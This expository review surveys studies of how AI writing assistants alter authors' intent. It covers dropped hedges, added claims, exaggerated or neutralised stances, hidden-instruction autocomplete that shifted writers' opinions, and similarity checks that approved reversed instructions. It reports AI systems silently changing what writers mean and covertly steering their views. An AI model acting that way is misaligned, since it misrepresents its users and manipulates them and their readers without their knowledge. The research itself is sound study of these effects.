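| Changed emphasis | A full sentence listing four objections to the cars | "Although the technology is imperfect" | gpt-5-mini, general |

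Dropped hedges and softened positions are opposite mistakes, so telling an assistant to sound more confident could prevent softened positions but cause more dropped hedges. An added claim can do harm even when it is true. The student who gave the 94% figure would have to defend a source the model chose. Changed emphasis is the hardest loss to identify, because the author may believe every sentence in the new version.

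Asking a model to expand a text invites new material, which excuses some of the additions but not the change from "probably" to "inevitable". The softened position is more worrying because it came from a grammar edit. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, but they support this with selected examples rather than a count.

Another experiment suggests that such changes may be uncommon in any one sentence. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models polished individual claims in response to requests such as "Can you fix the grammar of this text?", with an added instruction to preserve the meaning. Human annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. Even a low rate matters in a longer text. The students' first drafts averaged 26 sentences, and if each sentence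 had an independent 2% chance of changing meaning, a draft that long would have about a 41% chance of at least one change.

Abdulhai and colleagues also looked for changed emphasis in professional writing. They compared two reviews of each of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. A detection program had classed one review as human-written and the other as AI-generated. Lack of clarity filled 4.6% of the available slots for weaknesses in the human reviews and 1.9% in the AI reviews. The AI reviews more often raised scalability and reproducibility. They also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, but this difference of 0.3 is much smaller than the full point reported in the paper's abstract. These figures can't show that AI changed any particular reviewer's judgement, because nobody knows what the reviewers who used it would have written without it.

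### Why a high similarity score can hide a reversed claim

van Nuenen, whose rewritten personal narratives featured in the previous section, concluded that the models had changed mainly the style and not the content. The evidence was the cosine similarity between each original and its rewrite. Gemini's versions averaged 0.84, Claude's 0.85 and GPT-5.4's 0.90. Pairs of unrelated narratives scored only 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same embedding model, MiniLM.

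The two sets of measurements are compatible because they use different baselines. A rewrite can be much closer to its source than a stranger's story is, yet further from it than the author's own revision would have been. A score of 0.84 shows that the rewrite tells recognisably the same story, but the narrator may no longer make the same claims about it.

A sentence and its negation can have very similar embeddings. One reason, according to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), is that similarity scores mainly reflect topic, which a "not" leaves unchanged. Opposites also tend to appear in similar contexts, which can give them similar embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) found that changing "may" to "may very well" in a long sentence about Fulbright grants gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so the negation scored as the smaller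 change.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a program meant to catch edits that change an instruction's meaning. It compares the rewritten instruction with the original and flags the edit if their similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning, and it caught none. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The harmful edits scored between 0.83 and almost 1, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups reliably. The program did especially badly when "must" became "should", the kind of change that softens an author's position.

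These test sets were small, and a single annotator labelled them. Frias also found that some embeddings do register reversals. When pairs shared equal amounts of wording, the two best set-ups ranked a paraphrase closer than a reversal 79–90% of the time. But real edits aren't matched this way. A reversal often changes one word, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

Some of the evidence from Abdulhai and colleagues has the same weakness. Similarity doesn't reliably measure meaning, so a large shift on their plots can't prove that the meaning changed. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that models writing to a given summary produced text slightly more similar to the author's after seeing five samples of the author's writing, and suggests that a closer match in style raises the score. Part of the shift in the student essays could therefore come from their more formal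 style.

Other embeddings may not show such a shift. In *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a model rewrote 6,000 abstracts of US research grants. Their average distance from the previous year's grants, measured with an embedding called SPECTER2, barely changed. This suggests that the rewriting preserved their general subject matter, but an average could easily miss a reversed finding in a single abstract.

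The edited passages are better evidence of lost meaning than the plots, because a reader can see what the student claimed and what the model replaced it with. But small, inexpensive models made these edits. It is not yet known whether the strongest models of late 2026 make the same mistakes as often, and similarity scores can't show this.

### Essays about money and happiness

In the other study, participants wrote from scratch. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 100 native English speakers in the United States to two groups. The 55 people mentioned earlier, who wrote about money and happiness, were given a chatbot running gpt-4o-mini, and the other 45 were told not to use AI. Of the 55, 28 ignored the chatbot or mainly consulted it. People counted in this group only if they reported that the chatbot had generated less than 40% of their text and their transcripts supported this. The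 other 27 were heavy users.

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 100 essays written without AI were neutral, about 51 in every 100 by heavy users would be. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people without AI were with theirs. People who only consulted the chatbot gave similar ratings to people without AI, and their essays fell in much the same area of the embedding plot.

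The study randomly assigned who had the chatbot, but participants decided how much to use it, so the results don't establish that consulting a model is safe and letting it write is not. People without a strong opinion may have been more willing to hand the essay over, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers sorted participants into groups before analysing the results, which stopped them from choosing groups to fit the findings but doesn't solve this problem. Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who didn't would avoid it. If those who consulted the chatbot were exactly as neutral as the people without it, the increase across all 55 would be about 34%, which would be much harder to tell from chance in a study of this size.

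Consulting the chatbot also overlapped with having it write. One participant in the consulting group asked how to make a draft clearer, and the chatbot replied with rewritten sentences. The participant used several of them almost word for word in the final essay.

A heavy user's transcript shows how hard it is to trace where a neutral position came from. The user asked for ideas, received a list of ten, and then requested an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The user chose that position, but the chatbot had already suggested something close to it in its list. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that essays like this fail to convey what their users actually think, but their opening questionnaire covered AI and writing habits, not money and happiness. The user may have believed the balanced view all along or picked it up from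 the chatbot a minute earlier.

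## How suggestions change the writer's opinions

One transcript can't show whether a chatbot changed its user's mind, so researchers have to randomly assign which suggestions each writer sees and then ask for the writers' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, did this with 1,506 people in the United States.

### The social media experiment

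Participants saw a mock Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help, and the rest had an assistant running on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. When they stopped typing for about a second and a half, the assistant began to continue their text in grey letters at the cursor. They could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another, or keep typing.

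The researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided. For half of these participants, they gave the model a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. The model still tended to follow anyone who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

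Independent judges then rated every sentence in the posts. Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported its side. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), it moved the average post about 0.29 toward its side, or half a standard deviation. The shift was largest, at 0.38, among participants who took less than 160 seconds. They were paid, so they may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, but people who spent four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from suggestions.

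In a survey after the writing task, 35% of people who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the positive assistant. The positive assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. These effects were less than half as large as those on the posts, so a large part of the change in what people wrote didn't carry over to the opinions they reported.

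Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. At the end, participants reported what they had thought beforehand, and these answers also leaned slightly toward the assistant's side. Some people may have misremembered their earlier opinion. If so, asking an author late in a session what she originally meant is less reliable than it seems.

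### Five more topics and two kinds of warning

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) filled several of these gaps. It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

In the first experiment described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour the tests. Another group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose. On a five-point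 scale, people who had written with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than people who had written alone.

The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions. If the arguments alone changed people's minds, the two should have worked about equally well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased views into their own writing. That is plausible, but the difference could also come from attention, since people may skim a list and read more closely what appears in the middle of their own sentence.

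In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence by saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants' attitudes moved from their original positions toward the side the suggestions favored, while the control group's didn't move.

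About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start. But people who rejected arguments for testing were probably less keen on it to begin with, just as participants in the social media experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. That difference would make a shift toward testing harder to detect, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

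Warning participants that the assistant was biased didn't reduce its effect on their opinions. The researchers warned some before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and both groups shifted as much as people who got no warning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the early warning to work, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". One possible reason the warnings failed is that people who were warned knew the assistant was biased but not which arguments it had left out.

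### From an interrupted thought to a finished paragraph

Surveys show that people's opinions changed, but not what happened while they were writing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people in the United States and Britain write about social media with a similar one-sided assistant. Right afterwards, each participant watched a replay of the session with an interviewer, who paused it whenever a suggestion appeared and asked what the participant had been thinking.

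Suggestions interrupt the writer's thinking. Most people began by searching their memory. One remembered friends made during the pandemic, and another thought of his wife, who had lost friends in political arguments online. When they paused to frame a sentence, a suggestion appeared. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one man said. He tried to type fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

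When a suggestion appears, the writer's question changes from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this?" The second question is much easier to answer, and many participants accepted anything that didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but he accepted a run of suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Polished prose also made suggestions easier to accept. Another participant read the first few carefully, came to trust them, and then began pressing Tab to accept suggestions before reading to the end of the sentence.

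Writers build on the suggestions they accept. People shortened the text, swapped "however" for "but", and added examples from their own lives. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The edit reflected his doubt, but he was still working from the assistant's sentence. People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their subject. People may adapt the text much less when a model drafts the whole passage. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers edited AI-drafted opinion paragraphs only 23% of the time.

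**The writer feels in control.** Participants pointed out that they could reject or change anything. One saw in the replay that he had moved away from his neutral starting position, but he didn't mind because he could always have removed the words. He did decide whether to accept each suggestion, but he didn't control which ideas the assistant offered and never saw the ones it left out.

The participants were describing their own thinking, and people watching a replay can explain their choices too neatly. The sample was also small. But the participants described specific moments on the screen, which makes their accounts more reliable than general recollections.

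### How far suggestions predict the topics of a text

Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because the analysis looks more closely at the same people, it doesn't count as a replication.

Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. In the control group, pauses of the same length would have brought up suggestions for 72 seconds. The difference suggests that people spent at least about 40 seconds of the four-minute task evaluating suggestions.

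The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. Across all topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the essays ($R^2 = 0.85$). When the researchers counted only the words people had typed themselves, the figure was 51%.

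They also compared individual writers and found that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic went with 3.97 times the odds of that topic appearing in the essay. If 20% of writers would raise a topic without a suggestion, odds that much higher would mean about 50% raising it. The odds of a person writing about the topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

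These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The 85% describes averages over hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that one person's essay could be predicted as accurately. The odds have a more serious problem because the assistant continues what the writer has just typed. Somebody already writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, so the writer also influences the suggestions. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections. Each group also covered a narrower set of topics than people writing alone.

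A change of topic can alter an author's intent even when her opinion stays the same. One interviewee already agreed with the assistant that social media was harmful, but said afterwards that she would probably have given a different reason.

### Why opinions move

One explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Williams-Ceci outlined three ways this could happen. People may feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't quite believe, and change their opinion to match it (cognitive dissonance). People without a firm view may look at what they wrote and conclude that it is what they think (self-perception). Or the arguments they just wrote about may come to mind more easily when they answer the survey (biased scanning).

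Self-persuasion fits the interviews, in which people defended suggested claims with their own memories, and it explains why a list of the same arguments had less effect. It explains less well why people who accepted no suggestions also shifted. They may still have written about the suggested topics in their own words, as some people in the logs did. Their essays could be checked for a lean toward the model's side. If there was none, writing can't be the whole explanation for their shift.

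Bhat and colleagues also compare the assistant to a newspaper. Research on agenda-setting has found that the press has more influence over which issues people think about than over which opinions they hold. An assistant that keeps mentioning harms could similarly change a writer's opinion by drawing attention to them, even if its arguments are all sound. One interviewee said that after the suggestions he thought more about the drawbacks and "started thinking less about the pros". This effect overlaps with biased scanning, since both depend on which arguments are easiest to recall. If ease of recall is the main cause, reminding people of the missing arguments before the survey should undo much of the shift. A reminder should do less if people have changed their opinion to match what they wrote.

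A writer might also treat a suggestion as evidence of what other people think, especially well-informed people. The participant who learned to trust the suggestions said that they sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and "that's why I kinda started believing in it". In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants whose opinion the assistant supported thought it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it wasn't. But Jakesch and colleagues found no sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant, and the survey didn't ask what participants thought other people believed. The same model wrote the list of arguments, so its apparent expertise doesn't easily explain why the suggestions worked better than the list.

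Jakesch and colleagues doubt that good arguments explain the whole effect, because the posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of gradually. This evidence is fairly weak, since writers could already see a suggestion while writing that sentence. Self-persuasion and agenda-setting have the most support so far, and both may be at work. Williams-Ceci says the 2026 experiments weren't designed to tell the mechanisms apart.

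### Assistants that nobody has told to take sides

All these assistants had hidden instructions to argue for one side, which presumably few ordinary writing tools have. The research therefore shows what a company or government could do with a writing tool more clearly than what such tools do now. The research teams also overlap, since Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman co-wrote all three papers.

Evidence on models without such instructions comes mostly from conversations. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with chatbots for three minutes per topic. For each topic, they chose the models whose answers leaned furthest left or right. In some conversations they instructed a model to argue one side, and in others they instructed the same model only to stay on topic and behave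 naturally.

Models instructed to argue moved people 10.6 percentage points further than the same models without those instructions. Without the instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, with uncertainty small enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had said would matter. This is good evidence that a short chat with an ordinary model doesn't shift people much. But participants answered only "support" or "oppose", which can miss a small change, and they weren't writing anything they would have to sign.

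Models can slant a text even when they aren't told to take a side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning. The posts still shifted, for instance toward gun control and against atheism. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the assistant also moved Indian participants' writing toward Western norms without being told to. Both studies measured texts and not beliefs, as did the money and happiness experiment, which comes closest to testing ordinary chat-based writing.

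An ordinary assistant may also follow the writer's opinions more than it influences them. GPT-3 did so until the researchers added the extra instruction. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated controversial topics with a chatbot that had its own opinions, and the chatbot's position moved substantially toward theirs during the conversation. An author who uses such an assistant may keep her opinion but hear few objections to it.

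A small slant can still reach a writer through other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with a standard equation for how opinions spread, in which an AI tool edits what people read:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\bigl(x_j(t)\bigr)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at step $t$, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and $\lambda_i$ is the weight they give their starting opinion. $W_{ij}$ is the weight they give person $j$, and $f$ is the change the AI makes to $j$'s posts. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 1, so a neutral post reads as 0.55. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 20%, opinions settle at about 0.64, a shift nearly three times that of one edit. If they give it 50%, opinions settle at about 0.55, so the shift is not amplified. The result depends on how much weight people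 give their starting opinions, and it assumes that all posts pass through the AI.

### Familiar topics, long sessions and lasting effects

Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because people's views on it are less entrenched than on more controversial topics. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots, included covenant marriage, which some participants may never have thought about. Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the death penalty, which is a harder test, but their participants were also writing because researchers had assigned them a topic. The woman with the bus letter wrote because she had waited at a stop where no bus came, and a few suggestions would probably not persuade her that the service is fine. They could more easily change her view of something she hasn't thought about, such as who is to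 blame for the poor service. People who work out their ideas while drafting, as the graduate students recorded by Le and colleagues often did, may be more open to influence.

The experiments were also short. In the 2023 study, the average participant spent about six minutes on the whole task. A book or report can take months and involve thousands of suggestions. Dolan notes that nobody knows whether the effect grows with repeated exposure. It might, or the author might learn to recognise patterns in the suggestions and discount them.

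The 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, so the best evidence on how long effects last comes from studies of chatbots designed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with such a chatbot for nine minutes on average. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. Interaction mattered, as it did with autocomplete. Conversations changed attitudes 41–52% more than a written message from the same model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

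Opinions picked up during co-writing might fade in the same way, or they might last longer, because an author may reread the text, publish it and have to defend it.

### A good argument and an unnoticed influence

An assistant can change an author's mind without wronging her. Suppose the woman asks why the buses are late. The assistant, as a good editor might, tells her the operator is short of drivers and shows her the council report documenting the shortage. She reads it and decides to blame the operator instead. She knows she was offered a reason, she can check it, and she can explain to anyone why she changed the letter.

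Now suppose that whenever she pauses, the assistant completes her sentence with another way in which the council ignored passengers. Each suggestion may be true, and she accepts only those she agrees with. She ends up sure that the council doesn't care, and never considers the shortage of drivers. She would find it hard to object to any one suggestion, because the influence comes from which ones she saw. One useful test is whether she would keep her new opinion after seeing what the assistant left out.

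People often can't say which article or conversation changed their minds, so failing to notice an influence doesn't prove that it was illegitimate. Many people in the 2023 experiment who denied that the assistant had influenced them may also have been right. Only about 20% of those whose opinion it opposed said it had inspired or changed their argument, but the share who thought social media was good for society rose by only ten percentage points with the positive assistant.

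More troubling, few people noticed the bias. Among people whose opinion the assistant supported, only 10% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable. Even among those whose opinion it opposed, only 30% disagreed. The failed warnings also suggest that knowing about a bias is not enough to correct for it.

Bhat and colleagues therefore suggest changing when and where suggestions appear. An assistant could complete sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and put new ideas, with alternatives, in a sidebar for her to consult when she chooses. They haven't tested this design, but it follows from what their participants described, since it would give writers time to finish a thought before reading a suggestion.

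## How far an author's approval shows that a text is faithful

People using autocomplete decide on a few words at a time, often mid-thought. Someone who asks for a whole paragraph can read it through and correct or discard it, so her approval ought to be better evidence that it says what she meant. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested how good that evidence is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, which reports five linked studies with 2,939 writers and almost 20,000 readers.

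### Two paragraphs on the same opinion

In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on each of three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o) received the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph, and wrote its own version. The writers were told to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

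Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were tiny. They preferred the AI version to the paragraph they had already written in 63% of cases, preferred their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Choosing the AI version saved them no effort, unlike leaving it unedited. In 52% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

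Smooth prose may give people fewer reasons to change something. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people revising scientific abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they thought the AI-written ones were closer to ready for submission. The difference came mainly from features of the text, such as readability, rather than from people's beliefs about AI. People with doctorates, however, edited the AI abstracts more heavily, perhaps because they saw problems that others missed.

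### What readers made of the writers

Another 10,017 people then rated the political paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced some of them. They answered 29 questions about each paragraph and its writer. The main analysis included the writers' edits and left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own, so it covers only texts that people might plausibly have sent.

Every one of the 29 ratings shifted. The table gives some of the changes on 100-point scales.

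| Readers' impression | Average change with AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also judged the writers' backgrounds differently. With AI, the odds of a reader placing a writer in a higher band of education were 5.3 times as high, and the odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. All three models shifted nearly every impression in the same direction.

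The changes were largest for people whose own writing made the weakest impression. Writers who had sounded unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. A cautious writer can lose both voice and intent when the text is made to sound more confident.

The shift was smaller when the model had more to work from. Across the 20 ratings on 100-point scales, the average shift was about 10 points when the model had only the rating or the bullet points, 6.0 when it had the full paragraph and a request to "improve" it, and 4.8 when the request was to "rewrite" it. So even writers who supplied a complete draft and could then correct the result came across differently.

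### Changes that writers disliked and approved anyway

Röttger and colleagues asked the same writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable different changes by an AI assistant would be. The writers gave 81 to seeming clearer, 73 to seeming more informative, and only 35 to seeming more politically extreme. Yet they had just approved paragraphs that had this last effect.

The writers may not have known this could happen. To find out, the researchers repeated the writing task with 669 new people, most of whom saw a warning before editing and again before choosing. Some warnings described changes that writers dislike, such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Others described welcome changes, or both kinds. No warning reliably affected how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it.

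This result is consistent with the autocomplete experiments, in which warnings failed. It makes it unlikely that writers simply didn't know what AI tends to do, but it doesn't show that they noticed the exaggeration in their own paragraphs and accepted it. A general warning doesn't identify which sentences exaggerate. A fairer test of informed approval would show writers how strangers had read both versions, then let them choose again.

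### A prompt that failed and a filter that worked

Even if writers don't correct the exaggeration, the model might be able to avoid it. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways of preventing it with 769 more writers, and models wrote all of these writers' paragraphs from bullet points. One way was to add 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes people's positions look more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. The exaggeration fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

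The other method, called reranking, generates several paragraphs and picks one. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicts where readers will place an AI paragraph on the issue, from 0 to 100. The other looks at the writer's bullet points and predicts where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have produced alone. The assistant wrote ten candidates, and a program compared each candidate's predicted position $s_k$ with the writer's predicted position $s^{\text{target}}$:

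$$\delta_k=\lvert s_k-50\rvert-\lvert s^{\text{target}}-50\rvert$$

Because 50 is the neutral midpoint, $\delta_k$ is positive when a candidate looks more extreme than the writer's own paragraph would, and negative when it looks milder. The program multiplied the size of the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was milder, because more writers objected to being exaggerated than to being toned down. It then chose the candidate with the lowest result.

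Suppose the bullet points from the woman with the bus letter predict a position of 70. A paragraph at 76 is 6 points more extreme and scores 4.1. A paragraph at 62 is 8 points milder and scores 3.6, so the program picks it even though it is further from her position. The formula also ignores which side a paragraph takes, so one at 30, arguing against her, would get a perfect score of 0. A model is unlikely to reverse her bullet points like that, but the example shows how narrow the researchers' target was.

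Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the resulting paragraphs to their own in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking.

Preference probably fell because writers who seemed extreme to readers also tended to seem confident and clear. Choosing milder paragraphs therefore removed about 27% of the gain in each of those two qualities, which writers liked. The model also produced the candidates in batches of five instead of one at a time, which might explain part of the drop. Either way, a company that judged its assistant by which version users preferred would have rejected the more faithful one. Röttger and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection explains much of the distortion, since developers train their models to produce what human raters like.

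### What readers did next

The last two studies tested whether the changed impressions affect readers' behaviour. In one, 802 readers received 20p per paragraph and could send any of it to the writer. They believed the writer would get three times what they sent and could return some of it. They sent AI-assisted writers 1.6p more on average than writers who had worked alone. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further, on a 100-point scale, toward the position the paragraph argued for.

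Both effects were concentrated in the paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions most. In those paragraphs, the extra trust was worth 2.5p and the extra persuasion was 2.9 points. Where AI had changed impressions little, the extra trust was worth 0.6p and there was no clear gain in persuasion.

Better writing, rather than the distortion itself, may have won readers over. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the highly distorted pairs probably include many poor originals that any competent rewrite would have improved on. The measure of distortion also counted welcome changes, such as greater clarity. Still, readers may prefer a paragraph that misrepresents the writer, which gives the writer a reason to approve it.

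### More extreme or more neutral?

The writers in these studies came across as more extreme, but in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness. The tasks were very different, so the findings may not conflict.

Röttger's writers had taken a position before the model wrote anything, and the model had that position to work from. A heavy user in the other experiment could ask for ideas or a whole essay before taking a side. The question of whether money leads to happiness also invites the answer "up to a point". *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In that paper, requests for help with writing drew more polarised responses from GPT-5.4 mini than other requests did, because the user had asked for a one-sided text.

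Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) show in *Stance Drift* that one model can do both. They gave models a debating proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for an argument. A fresh copy of the same model then judged which position the argument took. With GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the money essays, the judged position matched the assigned one 93% of the time for "agree strongly" and 72% for "neutral", but only 11% for "agree". With the newer GPT-5.4, the match for "agree" was 15%. Across the models, moderate positions shifted to the extreme far more than extreme ones softened. An assistant like this would exaggerate the views of a writer who leans one way and mostly leave an undecided writer's views neutral.

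A small comparison with human readers suggested that some of the drift in that experiment probably comes from the model that did the reading. Röttger's readers were all people, however, so the exaggeration does not come only from using models as judges.

The studies also measured different things. Röttger and colleagues averaged how far readers placed each writer from the midpoint, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted how many essays a model classed as neutral. That average can rise even if some texts become milder, as a student's case against self-driving cars did after a grammar edit. Nobody has yet settled the matter by giving the same people the same topic and varying only whether they tell the assistant their position first.

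### Editing a draft until it sounds right

Political opinions are a hard test of whether a text keeps its author's intent, but people may be more willing to give up their own voice when writing them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each of the 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For other texts, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to match their own style, a process called post-editing.

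Editing moved the texts closer to each participant's own writing, and more so than to other people's writing, as measured by LUAR, the model trained to recognise authors. The gain was 0.55 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$). For example, participants replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

Yet the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the participant's own ($g = -1.43$). They were also more like other participants' edited texts than like anything the same participant had written alone. The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited texts just as representative of their personal style as the ones they had written without help. Their ratings of the AI-drafted texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). When asked how they would like to handle such writing in future,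 58 chose post-editing, 20 chose writing alone and 3 chose using the model's draft unedited.

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may know the famous signs of AI writing, such as em dashes and the word "delve", and overlook the rest, or that LUAR may respond to features that have little to do with what people mean by their own style. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the participants because LUAR had only two unassisted texts from each person, and these came from different tasks. Since LUAR also reacts to topic, an apology could look unlike the same person's wedding vows even if both were in their usual voice.

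Under either explanation, approval doesn't fully show that a text is faithful. If people overlook the traces, they haven't approved them. If LUAR measures the wrong thing, the participants may be right, but someone who knows them would have to confirm it, and no such reader took part. The vows and apologies also contained invented details and weren't delivered to anyone. A person about to read vows at a real wedding would probably edit more carefully.

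The heavy chatbot users in the money experiment were satisfied with essays they felt were less in their own voice, so satisfaction is an even weaker sign of faithfulness than a direct judgement of style. The post-editing participants had been working on style for several minutes and may have judged their texts partly by how much they had changed the first draft.

### The feeling that a text is one's own

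Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. It grows with the control a person has over the thing and the effort they put into it. Writing with AI usually weakens it. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports a drop of about one point on its rating scale, and personalising the assistant recovered less than half a point.

People may put their names to a text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing one themselves, editing up to 30 words of one by GPT-3, choosing among three, or receiving one. With all three AI methods, participants tended to say that the text belonged more to the AI than to them. But when they posted the cards online and filled in the author's name, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned AI for any method.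 One participant explained that AI "is really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say".

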